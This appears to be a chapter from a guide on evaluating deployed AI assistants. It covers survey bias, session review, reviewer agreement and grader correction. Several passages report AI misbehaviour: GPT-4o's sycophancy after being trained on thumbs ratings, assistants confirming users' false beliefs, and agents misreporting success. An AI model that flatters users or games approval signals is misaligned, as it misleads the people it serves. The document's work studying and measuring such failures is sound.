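Most participants had played with others only on a local network, and fewer than 16% of Americans had broadband. The participants knew what control they would lose, but they had never experienced quick, fair matches against a large online population. Hopson now thinks the data accurately reflected what some players would say when they first heard of the system. The researchers could have used the data to improve how the game introduced the system.

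The episode doesn't prove that designers should overrule surveys. Bungie's team had not spotted the flaw in the study, and one of them later told Hopson that no result would have changed their minds, so they would have gone ahead even if the players had been right.

If the shop asked customers "Would you let the assistant issue refunds without a member of staff?", they would have to make a similar prediction. Customers who have never had such a refund may think mostly of what could go wrong. The shop could instead offer the service to a small group, with a person available on request, and ask them about it after they receive their refunds. Their answers to "Would you use the assistant again?" would also be predictions, but the shop could eventually check them against the log.

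### GPT-4o and the two uses of a thumbs-up

Ratings from people who have used a product can also mislead, because people can enjoy something that is bad for them. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, after users in a trial had liked the new version. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company considered this behaviour unsafe as well as unpleasant, because people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

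OpenAI had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data for two purposes, one of which was training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. These signals can cover correctness, safety and whether users like the response. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs data. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Users sometimes prefer agreeable responses, so the thumbs signal probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

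The other purpose was testing. Before a release, OpenAI ran an A/B test, which compares versions of a product among real users. It gave the new model to a small number of people and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between responses shown side by side, and their patterns of use. They seemed to like the new model.

Using the same kind of rating to train a model and to test it weakens the test. If training teaches a model to earn thumbs-ups, it will tend to earn more of them in the test, whether its answers have become more useful or just more flattering. OpenAI's own explanation is that its A/B tests lacked the signals to show sycophancy in enough detail.

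The other checks also failed to identify sycophancy clearly. Tests on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release tracked sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time, yet its expert testers did not flag it explicitly. Some were more concerned about changes in tone and style, and some thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI relied on the favourable numbers over these impressions and later called that the wrong decision.

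| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began the rollout |
| Friday 25 April | Completed the rollout |
| Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 April | Monitored early use and internal signals, including user feedback; by Sunday it was clear that the behaviour fell short |
| Late on Sunday 27 April | Changed the model's instructions to reduce the harm quickly |
| Monday 28 April | Began a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours |
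| Friday 2 May | Published its detailed account |

So user feedback was one of the signals OpenAI watched after release, although the company doesn't say what kind of feedback or how much it contributed. Its early account also gives no figures for the A/B test or the effect of each training change, so the thumbs signal may have been a major cause or a fairly small one.

OpenAI then changed how it approves releases. It said it would block launches over problems with behaviour, including hallucination, deception, reliability and personality, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good. It added tests for sycophancy to its release process and promised to give more weight to experts' hands-on impressions. It also planned, in some cases, a trial phase for volunteers to give direct feedback, and said it would announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

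### How users rate conversations that may harm them

OpenAI's case concerns one model, but users also rated risky conversations favourably in a much larger dataset. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations with Claude that could disempower people, meaning that they could lead someone to hold inaccurate beliefs, make value judgements that aren't truly their own, or act against their own values. For example, Claude might confirm a user's theory that colleagues are spying on them, or write a message to a partner that the user sends and regrets.

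A transcript seldom shows someone's values or what happened after the conversation, so the researchers mainly measured potential, meaning features of a conversation that make harm more likely. Claude Opus 4.5 graded this potential from "none" to "severe", and over 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's. Among 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, about 1 in 1,300 had severe potential for false beliefs, the most common severe type.

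To see how users felt, Sharma and colleagues analyzed a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms had a higher share of thumbs-ups than the average for all rated conversations.

The pattern changed when the transcript contained signs that harm had occurred. Ratings fell well below average when users appeared to have acted against their values or adopted someone else's, and these users often expressed regret. But ratings stayed above average when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, as one would expect if they didn't know the beliefs were false. The shop has the same problem with customers who believe a wrong return period.

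These results don't show that users want to be misled. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, so a user may have liked other parts of it, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful response. The signs of harm are also incomplete, since someone who regrets sending a message may never return to the conversation to say so. Anthropic adds in its summary of the study that people who give ratings may be unrepresentative and probably over-report both very good and very bad conversations. Still, if people generally noticed and disliked these features, we would expect lower ratings, not higher ones.

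Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a system that scores responses for training would favour disempowering ones. They used a preference model, which predicts the responses people will prefer, trained to value helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 responses to each of 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, and the preference model chose the best from larger and larger groups of these responses. The share of disempowering choices neither rose nor fell substantially as the groups grew. So the preference model did not have the strong bias that users' raw thumbs ratings might suggest, but it didn't protect users from disempowering responses either.

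The same ratings are an example of the non-response problem. Between late 2024 and late 2025, the share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm increased. The assistant may have become worse in this respect, but the people who give ratings may also have changed. Suppose that 1,000 rated conversations include 30 risky ones and 600 with complaints about basic mistakes. If a better model cuts those complaints to 100, only 500 rated conversations remain, and the risky share rises from 3% to 6% although there are still 30 risky conversations.

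Sharma and colleagues checked one alternative explanation, that people were rating more conversations about high-risk subjects such as relationships. These subjects became more common, but the rate of risky conversations within them also rose, so the mix of subjects can't explain the whole increase. Like weighting by task, this check can't rule out the possibility that different users were giving ratings within each subject. The researchers don't attribute the trend to any single cause.

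### What ratings remain good for

OpenAI still considers thumbs data useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Negative ratings are a good way for the shop to find sessions worth reviewing, even though their number is a poor estimate of how many customers are unhappy. Ratings are also good evidence on tone and clarity, which customers can judge for themselves.

Surveys can help to compare two versions if the shop assigns customers to them at random and asks the same question in the same place. Suppose the old version leaves 20% of customers dissatisfied and the new one 15%, with the earlier reply rates of 8% for dissatisfied customers and 3% for the rest. Among the replies, 40% would be dissatisfied with the old version and 32% with the new one. Both figures are too high, but they still correctly show that the new version leaves fewer customers dissatisfied.

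This fails if the new version changes who replies. Suppose it flatters customers, leaving true dissatisfaction at 20% but raising the reply rate among satisfied customers from 3% to 4%. The survey now shows 33% dissatisfied, almost the same apparent improvement as before. The overall reply rate would rise from 4% to 4.8%, which gives the shop a reason to be suspicious. To find out whether the new version is better, the shop would have to check a random sample of the system's answers from both versions against the order records and the policy text, and keep the results out of any training.

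## Recording and reviewing whole sessions

The shop's reviewers need a replayable record of each session to check a random sample of answers. In a *Halo* playtest, a video of the screen captured nearly everything relevant because the whole match took place there. But no single recording can cover a support session, which includes events on the customer's screen, events on the shop's servers and whatever the customer does afterwards.

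### Transcripts, traces and screen recordings

| Recording | What it shows | What it misses | Cost of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | Everything the customer and the assistant wrote | Tool calls, and anything the customer did outside the chat | Lowest: a few minutes of reading |
| Agent trace | Each model call and tool call, with its result | What the customer saw and did | Higher: often dozens of steps, and the reviewer has to understand the tools |
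| Screen recording | What was on the screen, including pauses, scrolling and copying | What happened on the servers, and why the customer paused | Highest: watching takes about as long as the session, and video is hard to search |

A transcript records only the chat, so it omits what the customer did with the answer. Suppose the assistant wrongly tells two customers that they have 14 days to return a toaster. One of them checks the shop's website, finds that she has 30 days and sends the toaster back in the third week. The other throws away the receipt. Both ended the chat with "OK, thanks", so their transcripts are identical. A screen recording might show the visit to the website, but not the customer throwing away the receipt.

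Traces are more useful when the assistant acts as well as talks. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that carry out tasks on websites. At each step, their traces record the state of the web page, the agent's written reasoning and its next action. The reasoning can help a reviewer work out why an agent clicked the wrong button, but the model wrote it, so reviewers should check it just as they would check the agent's claim that it succeeded.

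Long traces take a lot of work to review. *Failure as a Process* (2026) examined 1,794 traces of coding agents, with over 63,000 steps in total, or about 35 per trace, and judged them too laborious to label by hand alone. The traces recorded every action but not where an error began, so someone had to read them to find out.

### Finding new kinds of failure

The shop should start with a random sample of sessions, since some failures raise no error. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that the usual advice to start with at least 100 traces is not based on any measurement. A sample of 100 has a 95% chance of including at least one case of a failure that affects 3% of sessions, but only a 39% chance if the failure affects 0.5%. The shop would need about 600 sessions for a 95% chance of seeing the rarer failure.

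The software should hide the customer's rating from reviewers, because someone who knows that the customer was happy may read the session less critically. It should also hide any automated grader's verdict until it has stored the reviewer's own judgement, so that the shop can use the grader's help and still measure agreement fairly. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), outside annotators judged 106 traces of a web agent before and after seeing an automated grader's verdict. After seeing it, they changed 16.6% of their judgements on whether the task had succeeded, nearly always from success to failure. The grader had often identified something they had missed, but its verdict may also have led them to change some correct judgements.

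Reviewers should first read sessions without a fixed list of failures. In *AgentRx* (2026), three annotators read traces step by step. For each failure, including those the agent later recovered from, they wrote down the step, a short concrete description and the reason. They reused descriptions that fitted new cases and periodically merged related ones into broader categories. At the shop, a reviewer might write "Turn 3: gives the delivery date of the customer's other parcel". After several such notes, the reviewers could create the category "Confuses two orders".

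*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* suggests finishing the reading before sorting the notes into roughly five to ten themes. It describes a project whose early list of categories missed the failures that turned out to be most common in its traces.

If reviewers already know that a session failed, working backwards from the failure is a better way to find its cause than reading forwards. The annotators in *CodeTracer* (2026) started from a failed test and looked for the step that directly caused it, then for the cause of that step, until they found no earlier error. A reviewer at the shop could start from a missing order in the same way. Reading forwards is still better for discovering new kinds of failure.

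The categories then go into a codebook, which lists each label with a definition, rules for doubtful cases and examples. One label would be "promise without action". *AgentRx* froze its definitions at this point and went back to relabel the traces read earlier. Without that step, the same label could mean different things in the first and last sessions.

### Measuring agreement between reviewers

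To test the codebook, two reviewers label the same sessions separately. Suppose they look for one kind of failure in 100 sessions, with these invented results:

| | B: failure | B: no failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: failure** | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| **A: no failure** | 5 | 75 | 80 |
| **Total** | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The reviewers agree on 90 sessions, but they would have agreed on many of them by luck. Each reviewer marks 20% of sessions as failures. If they did so at random, both would choose "failure" in 4% of sessions (0.2 × 0.2) and "no failure" in 64% (0.8 × 0.8), so they would agree 68% of the time. Cohen's kappa measures how far the reviewers get from this chance level towards perfect agreement:

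kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.90 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or 0.69. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than expected by chance.

Kappa is unstable when failures are rare. Suppose two reviewers each mark two of the same 100 sessions as failures, with no session marked by both. They agree on 96% of sessions, but chance agreement is 96.08%, so kappa is −0.02. If they had marked one session in common, kappa would be 0.49.

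This also happens in practice. In *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026), two groups of people gave identical scores to 97.05% of the items on one measure, but kappa was −0.01 because nearly every item received the top score. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports kappas of −0.01 and −0.02 between an automated grader and people for two rare kinds of misconduct by coding agents, although the same grader scored 0.85 on another measure. The shop should therefore add suspected failures to the sessions that both reviewers label, and report the four counts along with kappa.

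Reviewers agree more on some questions than on others. In *CodeTracer*, two annotators labelled a random 15% of the traces and reached a kappa of 0.73 on which step was critical to the error. Experts in *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), who rated people's skills in conversations about conflict resolution and project management, reached only 0.45 to 0.64 after several rounds of training. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) reports that failures with concrete evidence, such as a code file that contradicts the agent's report, are easier to judge than failures in the agent's reasoning. The shop's reviewers will probably agree more often on whether an order exists than on whether an explanation was patronising.

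In *Failure as a Process*, two people checked every label, and their agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.78 to 0.94, but both worked from a draft by Claude Opus 4.6 and could have left the same mistakes in place.

The shop should calculate kappa before the reviewers discuss their disagreements, as *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) did. The reviewers should then test the revised codebook on new sessions, because a test on the old ones would mostly show that they remember what they agreed.

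### Extending the review with an automated grader

Once people can apply the codebook consistently, the shop can have a language model use it to label every session. *CooperBench* (2026) did this for coordination failures between coding agents. The researchers developed the categories by hand, settled their disagreements and then had a model apply the definitions, quoting a short piece of evidence for each label. Human experts independently labelled 50 random traces and agreed with the model on 48 (96%), though with so few traces the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 87% to 99%.

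Rosset and colleagues found that models writing grading criteria often invented requirements that weren't in the task. When a model wrote the criteria and scored the trace in one step, it also tended to fit the criteria to what the agent had done. The team therefore had the model write the criteria from the task alone, before it saw the trace.

Their grader also scores the agent's work separately from the outcome. An agent that reaches the right product page but can't get past a login screen has worked well, but the user doesn't have the product. With only one score, the shop would either blame the assistant for a fault in the ordering tool or wrongly count the customer's problem as solved.

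### How well graders agree with experts and users

Lù and colleagues tested 12 automated graders on 1,302 traces that six experts had labelled. The traces came from four models attempting tasks in five benchmarks. No grader was right about more than 70% of the traces it called successful. For comparison, two experts agreed on 89.3% of the traces that both had labelled.

Rare problems were much harder to detect accurately. The experts had also marked unnecessary actions that could have side effects, such as buying products the user hadn't requested. A grader based on GPT-4o mini found 70.8% of the traces containing such actions, but only 7.2% of its flags were correct.

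Those graders used models that are now old. Rosset and colleagues built theirs on GPT-5.2 and compared it with human labels on two sets of web-agent traces. Its kappa with the human labels was 0.64 on the first set of 140 traces and 0.58 on the second set of 106, which outside annotators had judged. The annotators' agreement with each other on the second set was 0.53 to 0.57, so the grader agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other.

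These results look less favourable for monitoring. Rosset and colleagues report false positive rates of 1% and 8%, but a "positive" in their study is a success, so these are the shares of failed tasks that the grader accepted. It also rejected 32% and 31% of the tasks that people considered successful. That may be acceptable for someone who wants only clean examples to train a model. But if 0.5% of the shop's sessions failed, a grader with the error rates from the first set would flag about 32% of all sessions, and fewer than 2% of the flagged sessions would be actual failures.

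Human labels are also open to dispute. Rosset and colleagues used their own guidelines to re-examine 30 traces that the experts in Lù and colleagues' study had labelled successful, and judged eight to be failures. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found 13 studies in which graders agreed with experts in 66% to 96% of cases, with a median of 83%. But in one study, a grader agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time and with the majority of experts only 51% of the time.

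Graders do better when they can check the facts. *VeriCUA* (2026) describes a grader that inspects the application an agent has used instead of relying on screenshots. In tests with Android apps, it accepted 7.7% of failed tasks, while a model that judged from screenshots accepted 15.4%. The rate was lower partly because the grader gave no verdict in 18% of cases. The shop's grader should likewise have access to the order records and be able to answer "cannot tell".

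Agreement with experts also doesn't show that a grader can predict what users think. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), real users judged parts of personalised research reports. Researchers grouped each item a user disliked with two the same user liked, and asked four models to predict whether the user liked each one. The models had the same background material as the user, and six examples. None did better than always guessing "liked", which is right two times out of three. The shop can use a grader to apply its codebook, but it still has to ask customers whether they were satisfied.

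### Correcting the grader's count

Suppose 0.5% of the shop's 100,000 weekly sessions contain a serious failure, and an automated grader catches 80% of these (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 97% of the other sessions (its specificity). These figures are invented.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious failure | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| No serious failure | 2,985 | 96,515 | 99,500 |
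| Total | 3,385 | 96,615 | 100,000 |

The grader flags 3.4% of sessions, nearly seven times the true failure rate, and only 400 of its 3,385 flags (12%) are correct. This is because sessions without a serious failure outnumber the others by 199 to 1, so wrongly flagging 3% of them produces far more flags than the failures do.

If the shop knows the sensitivity and specificity, it can work back to the true rate. The flagged share consists of correct flags and false alarms:

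flagged share = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

flagged share = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity)

And solving for the true rate gives:

**true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

For the shop, the corrected rate is (0.03385 + 0.97 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.97 − 1), or 0.00385 ÷ 0.77, which is 0.5%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to automated graders. The paper also calculates a margin of error that includes the uncertainty from both the graded sessions and the smaller set of human labels used to estimate sensitivity and specificity.

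That margin can be very large when failures are rare. Suppose reviewers check 200 sessions without a serious failure and find that the grader cleared 194 of them, or 97%. The true specificity could plausibly be anywhere from about 94% to 99%, too wide a range to tell a failure rate of 0.5% from zero. To estimate the failure rate to within a quarter of a percentage point, the shop would need about 30,000 human-labeled sessions to measure the grader's specificity. It would need only about 3,100 for the same precision if people counted failures in a random sample.

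Lee and colleagues found that a corrected grader has its greatest advantage over using human labels alone when about half the answers are right. On a collection of human votes between pairs of chatbot answers, none of the seven graders they tested was accurate enough to have that advantage. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, so whether a grader has the advantage depends on the task as well as the grader.

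The shop's grader is therefore more useful for finding serious failures than for counting them. At three minutes per session, reviewers could check all 3,385 flagged sessions in about 169 hours and confirm 400 failures. If they spent the same time on randomly chosen sessions, they would find about 17 failures. They still need to read some random sessions, because the 100 failures that the grader misses may have something in common, such as a language it handles badly.

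### When the grader changes

If the grader's specificity falls from 97% to 96%, it wrongly flags 3,980 sessions instead of 2,985. The total number of flagged sessions rises by 29%, from 3,385 to 4,380, even though the assistant performs as well as before.

The correction makes this worse if the shop doesn't notice that specificity has fallen. With the old specificity of 97%, the formula gives (0.0438 − 0.03) ÷ 0.77, or 1.8%. The shop would conclude that serious failures had more than tripled.

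A change of this size could easily result from an update to the model behind the grader. Rosset and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 in an older grader and changed nothing else. On their set of 140 traces, the share of failures it caught rose from 55% to 90%, but the share of successes it correctly passed fell from 76% to 56%. Small edits to the instructions also matter. In *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026), adding one sentence that asked GPT-5.4 to judge more conservatively raised its agreement with people (kappa) from 0.40 to 0.48.

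The grader's error rates can also change when the grader itself stays the same. The correction assumes that they depend only on whether a session really failed. Under that assumption, the shop can keep using its old estimates even if failures become more common. But *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the assumption can fail when the grader assesses a different model. Fiedler had Mistral Large grade two other models' answers to biology questions. Its sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, the denominator of the formula, was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. A value of 0 would mean that the grader couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones at all. Fiedler also found a case in which using one set of error rates for both models led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which model was better.

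The shop should therefore keep the grader's model, instructions and settings at a fixed version, and store that version with every label. Before changing any of them, it should run the old and new graders on the same set of human-labelled sessions. If specificity drops by even one point, reviewers can then find the sessions that only the new version flags wrongly and read them to see why. When the assistant changes, reviewers have to label a fresh sample before the shop can trust the grader's numbers again, because the existing set contains only the old assistant's answers.

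## Combining logs, surveys and sessions

The shop now has events in one database, survey answers in another, and transcripts and traces in a third. Suppose 40 customers in one day give a thumbs-down to an answer about refunds (all figures about the shop are invented). To find out why, a reviewer has to see what the assistant wrote to each of them, which tools it called and whether the money arrived. TRUE lined up its records using a common clock. The shop's servers handle many conversations at once, so the shop also needs identifiers to tell them apart.

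### Linking each answer to the right turn

The session identifier is already on every event and should also be on every survey answer and transcript. The order number then links the session to the refund ledger and the warehouse.

A survey answer, like a logged click, needs the identifier of the response it concerns. For example, a customer might ask about a late refund and then, in the same session, about the delivery date of a kettle. While reading the second response, she scrolls up and gives the first a thumbs-down. If the software stored only the session and the time, a reviewer would probably connect the rating to the second response and look for a fault in the delivery date. A rating of the whole session should stay linked to the session, and a question sent a week later ("Has your kettle arrived?") needs the order number as well.

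The clock on a customer's device may be wrong, so the times it logs need correcting. Suppose a customer presses stop at 14:03:10, while the assistant is still writing, and the server finishes its answer at 14:03:20. If her phone runs 100 seconds fast, its log will show that she pressed stop at 14:04:50, a minute and a half after the answer finished. The phone can send its current time with each batch of events, and the server can compare that with its own clock. Apart from a short network delay, the difference is the phone's error. The software should store the corrected times next to the originals, in case the correction is wrong.

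Joining the records can also distort the counts. Say 80 satisfied customers have sessions of two turns each, and 20 dissatisfied customers have sessions of eight turns. If the joined table has one row per turn, each group fills 160 rows, and dissatisfaction appears to be 50% instead of 20%. The shop should therefore count sessions rather than rows. It should also report how many survey answers it could not match and which devices they came from. If most of the unmatched answers come from the phone app, the joined results mainly describe customers who use the website.

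Linking the records lets a reviewer go from a chart to the sessions behind it. A chart of thumbs-down ratings might show refunds at 9% and everything else at 3%. The reviewer selects the refund bar, narrows it to one version of the refund tool, and gets a list of 120 sessions. Each session opens as a single timeline with the messages, tool calls, ratings and later order records. The reviewer reads 20 at random, because the first 20 on the list may all come from the same morning.

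The reviewer should also open some satisfied sessions from the same group for comparison. If 12 of the 20 dissatisfied customers had a slow order lookup, but so did 11 of 20 satisfied customers, the slow lookup probably isn't what annoyed people.

### When the records disagree

Linked records often conflict, and the kind of conflict gives the reviewer an idea of where to look.

| Conflict | What to suspect | What to check first |
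|---|---|---|
| Good rating, failed outcome | The customer believed a false promise | Whether the rating came before the outcome |
| Bad rating, normal log, correct outcome | A rude or confusing answer, a wrong statement, or a policy the customer dislikes | The transcript against the policy text |
| Good rating, errors in the log | A retry worked, or the rating concerns another turn | The next attempt, then the response identifier |
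| Promise in the transcript, no tool call in the log | The assistant never acted, or the log lost an event | The order record |
| Tool call accepted, customer reports that nothing happened | The request is still in a queue or failed later | The refund ledger |
| Objection in the chat, good rating at the end | The assistant corrected itself, or gave in to a mistaken customer | The policy text |
| Fast response in the server log, long wait in the screen recording | A slow page or connection | The time at which the answer appeared on the device |
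| Better ratings, same outcomes | A more flattering tone, or a change in who replies | The reply rate and the wording of the question |
| Users report saving time, measured times don't fall | Users misjudge the effect | Times for tasks assigned at random |

Before looking for a fault in the assistant, the reviewer should check that the records are linked correctly, since a rating joined to the wrong session can produce any of these conflicts. Two records may also disagree because they measure different things, such as how clear an answer was and what happened afterwards.

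Agreement between two records is weaker evidence when one depends on the other. In the case of the kettle that was not sent, the survey answer matched the transcript only because the customer had believed the assistant.

### Estimating the failures that nobody flagged

The conflicts in the table help to find individual failures. To estimate the total number of failures, the shop also has to review sessions in which nothing looks wrong. It can use two-stage sampling. First, software sorts all sessions into those with a warning sign, such as an error, a correction or a bad rating, and those without. Reviewers then check a random sample from each group against the order records and the policy text.

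| | Sessions | Reviewed | Failures found | Failure rate | Estimated failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 3,000 | 150 | 60 | 40% | 1,200 |
| Unflagged | 97,000 | 300 | 9 | 3% | 2,910 |
| All | 100,000 | 450 | 69 | 4.1% | 4,110 |

Each group's failure rate applies only to that group, so the estimate is

3,000 × (60 ÷ 150) + 97,000 × (9 ÷ 300) = 1,200 + 2,910 = 4,110

Dividing the 69 failures by the 450 reviews would give a failure rate of 15%, which is nearly four times too high because reviewers read 1 in 20 of the flagged sessions but only about 1 in 320 of the others.

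About 71% of the estimated failures (2,910 of 4,110) are in unflagged sessions. The flags are still informative, since a flagged session is 13 times as likely to have failed as an unflagged one. But unflagged sessions are 32 times as common, so they contain more failures in total.

The estimate is rough, mainly because it depends on just nine unflagged failures. The standard error, which measures how much an estimate would typically vary from one random sample to another, is for each group

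number of sessions × √(failure rate × (1 − failure rate) ÷ sessions reviewed)

The standard error is 120 for the flagged group and about 955 for the unflagged group. The combined standard error is the square root of the sum of their squares, or about 960. Two standard errors either side of 4,110 gives a range of roughly 2,200 to 6,000. With so few failures, the uncertainty is greater above the estimate than below it. The Wilson interval allows for this and gives a range of about 2,700 to 6,600. The unflagged share of failures could be from about 55% to 83%, so most failures very likely carried no flag.

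Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the unflagged group, so further reviews should cover unflagged sessions. Reading 1,200 of them instead of 300 would roughly halve the margin of error and take 45 more hours if each session takes three minutes.

A simple random sample of 450 sessions would have estimated the total about as precisely as the two-stage sample, but it would have contained only about 18 failures. Reviewers found 69 in the two-stage sample because they read more of the flagged sessions, so it is better for finding out how the assistant fails.

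If the shop reviewed only flagged sessions, it would estimate 1,200 failures and miss the other 2,910. It could also mistake a drop in complaints for a drop in failures. Suppose a new version of the assistant makes just as many mistakes but flatters customers, so fewer complain. The number of flagged sessions falls to 2,000, of which 40% are still failures. The shop would report that failures had dropped by a third, from 1,200 to 800, although the true total had not changed.

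Reviewers' mistakes matter most in the unflagged group. If they wrongly marked 1 in 100 of the good sessions there as failures, about 950 of the 2,910 estimated failures would actually be good sessions. A second reviewer should check every failure found in the sample of unflagged sessions. Some of the remaining failures may not be silent, because the customer may have complained in words that the flagging software didn't recognise.

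### Emotional use of ChatGPT

Researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab linked surveys to conversations on a much larger scale and then ran an experiment on some of the same questions. They studied affective use, in which people engage emotionally with a chatbot, such as by seeking comfort from it or treating it as a friend.

Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, used language models to label more than 3 million conversations without anyone reading them. The models first used five broad labels, such as loneliness and dependence, to find conversations that might be relevant, then checked those for 20 narrower signs, such as whether the user expressed affection or the assistant used a pet name.

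The researchers also showed an 11-question survey to heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode and to a random sample of other voice users. They received 4,076 replies and linked each one to the person's internal account identifier. Only around 400 respondents held more than 80% of their conversations in English, the only language the labels covered. Any operator who joins records should expect similar losses and report how many people remain. The survey appeared only on the website, so it missed people who never used ChatGPT on a computer, even though voice mode was at first available only on phones.

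Among those 400 or so people, the ones who called ChatGPT a friend generally had more conversations with signs of affection or support-seeking. This agreement gives some support to both the survey replies and the automated labels, since they have different weaknesses. But it doesn't show whether the chatbot encouraged these feelings or people brought them to it.

In a preliminary set of almost 400,000 conversations, most of the labels appeared 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in text. This difference doesn't by itself show that talking aloud makes people more emotional with a chatbot.

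To test this, the team randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice. They recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 completed the four-week trial. Participants used their assigned mode for at least five minutes a day and had personal topics, practical topics or a free choice. Nearly 70% had never used ChatGPT's voice mode before. Phang and colleagues found no clear evidence that voice led to more emotional conversations. The labels for the assistant's own messages even appeared more often in text than with either voice. The researchers concluded that people who want emotional engagement tend to choose voice. The platform data described voice conversations correctly but were a poor guide to how voice affects a given user.

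Phang and colleagues also reported better well-being among voice users after adjusting for how long people used the chatbot. That adjustment weakens the comparison because participants chose how much to use the chatbot after being randomly assigned a mode, and the mode may have influenced their choice. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found no significant effects of the assigned conditions on well-being in the October 2025 revision of the trial's main report, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in.

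Although the trial was randomised, the researchers didn't assign how much people used the chatbot, so this last finding is only a correlation. Longer use was associated with a decline in socialising (a correlation of −0.22, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship and 0 none). But people who socialised less at the start also used the chatbot slightly more (a correlation of −0.09). To find out whether heavy use causes harm, researchers would have to assign different amounts of use. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether the chatbot caused participants overall to become less lonely and socialise less over the four weeks.

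### What acceptance of code suggestions measured

Programmers were among the first language model users whose survey answers a company linked to their usage events. GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, records each suggestion it shows and whether the programmer accepts it. For *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (2022), Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues emailed a survey to 17,420 users and matched 2,047 replies to four weeks of these events.

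Researchers averaged each person's agreement with 12 statements, such as "I am more productive when using GitHub Copilot", and looked for the usage measure that best matched this score. The share of suggestions that people accepted matched it better than any measure of how long the accepted code survived, such as the share still there minutes later. This may be surprising, because a suggestion that the programmer soon deletes has wasted time.

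The correlation between acceptance rate and how productive people felt was only 0.24, so acceptance rate accounts for about 6% (0.24 squared) of the differences between people in how productive they felt. Ziegler and colleagues recommended acceptance rate for coarse monitoring and other methods for detailed questions. Because they measured how productive people felt, their result can't show whether a higher acceptance rate goes with faster or better work. It is also possible that people who like the tool accept more of its suggestions.

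### Developers who felt faster

METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, later compared developers' impressions with the time they spent. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed real tasks, and a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI on each one. They completed 246 tasks. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor and Anthropic's Claude models.

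| Record | Effect of allowing AI on time |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecasts before the tasks | 24% shorter |
| Developers' estimates after the study | 20% shorter |
| Comparison of the times reported for each task | 19% longer |

The times in the last row also came from the developers, who reported how long they had worked on each task. Becker and colleagues compared the two groups of tasks to work out whether AI had helped, so the developers didn't have to judge that themselves. To check the reported times, the researchers measured the length of the screen recordings that most developers made as they worked. For the tasks with recordings, the slowdown was 25% based on the recordings and 24% based on the reported times.

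The developers were fairly good at judging how long a task would take, but they were wrong about the effect of AI. One reason may be that nobody does the same task twice under the same conditions, so a developer who finishes in two hours with AI has to imagine how long the task would have taken without it.

The researchers also used the recordings to study how developers spent their time, labelling 143 hours of video in steps of about ten seconds. When AI was allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for answers and reviewing them. The recordings also helped to check compliance, showing that developers had used AI in 3 of the 54 labelled recordings of tasks where the rules forbade it.

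After the study, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor, so usage data alone could have made the tool look like a success. Some said working with AI took less effort, which may be a good reason to keep a tool even if it is slower. People can therefore keep using a tool, or accept its suggestions, for reasons other than speed.

The slowdown applies to experienced developers working on large projects they knew well, with models from early 2025. METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025 and published the results the following February (METR, 2026). The trial included 57 developers and more than 800 tasks.

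| Group | Estimated effect of AI on time | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
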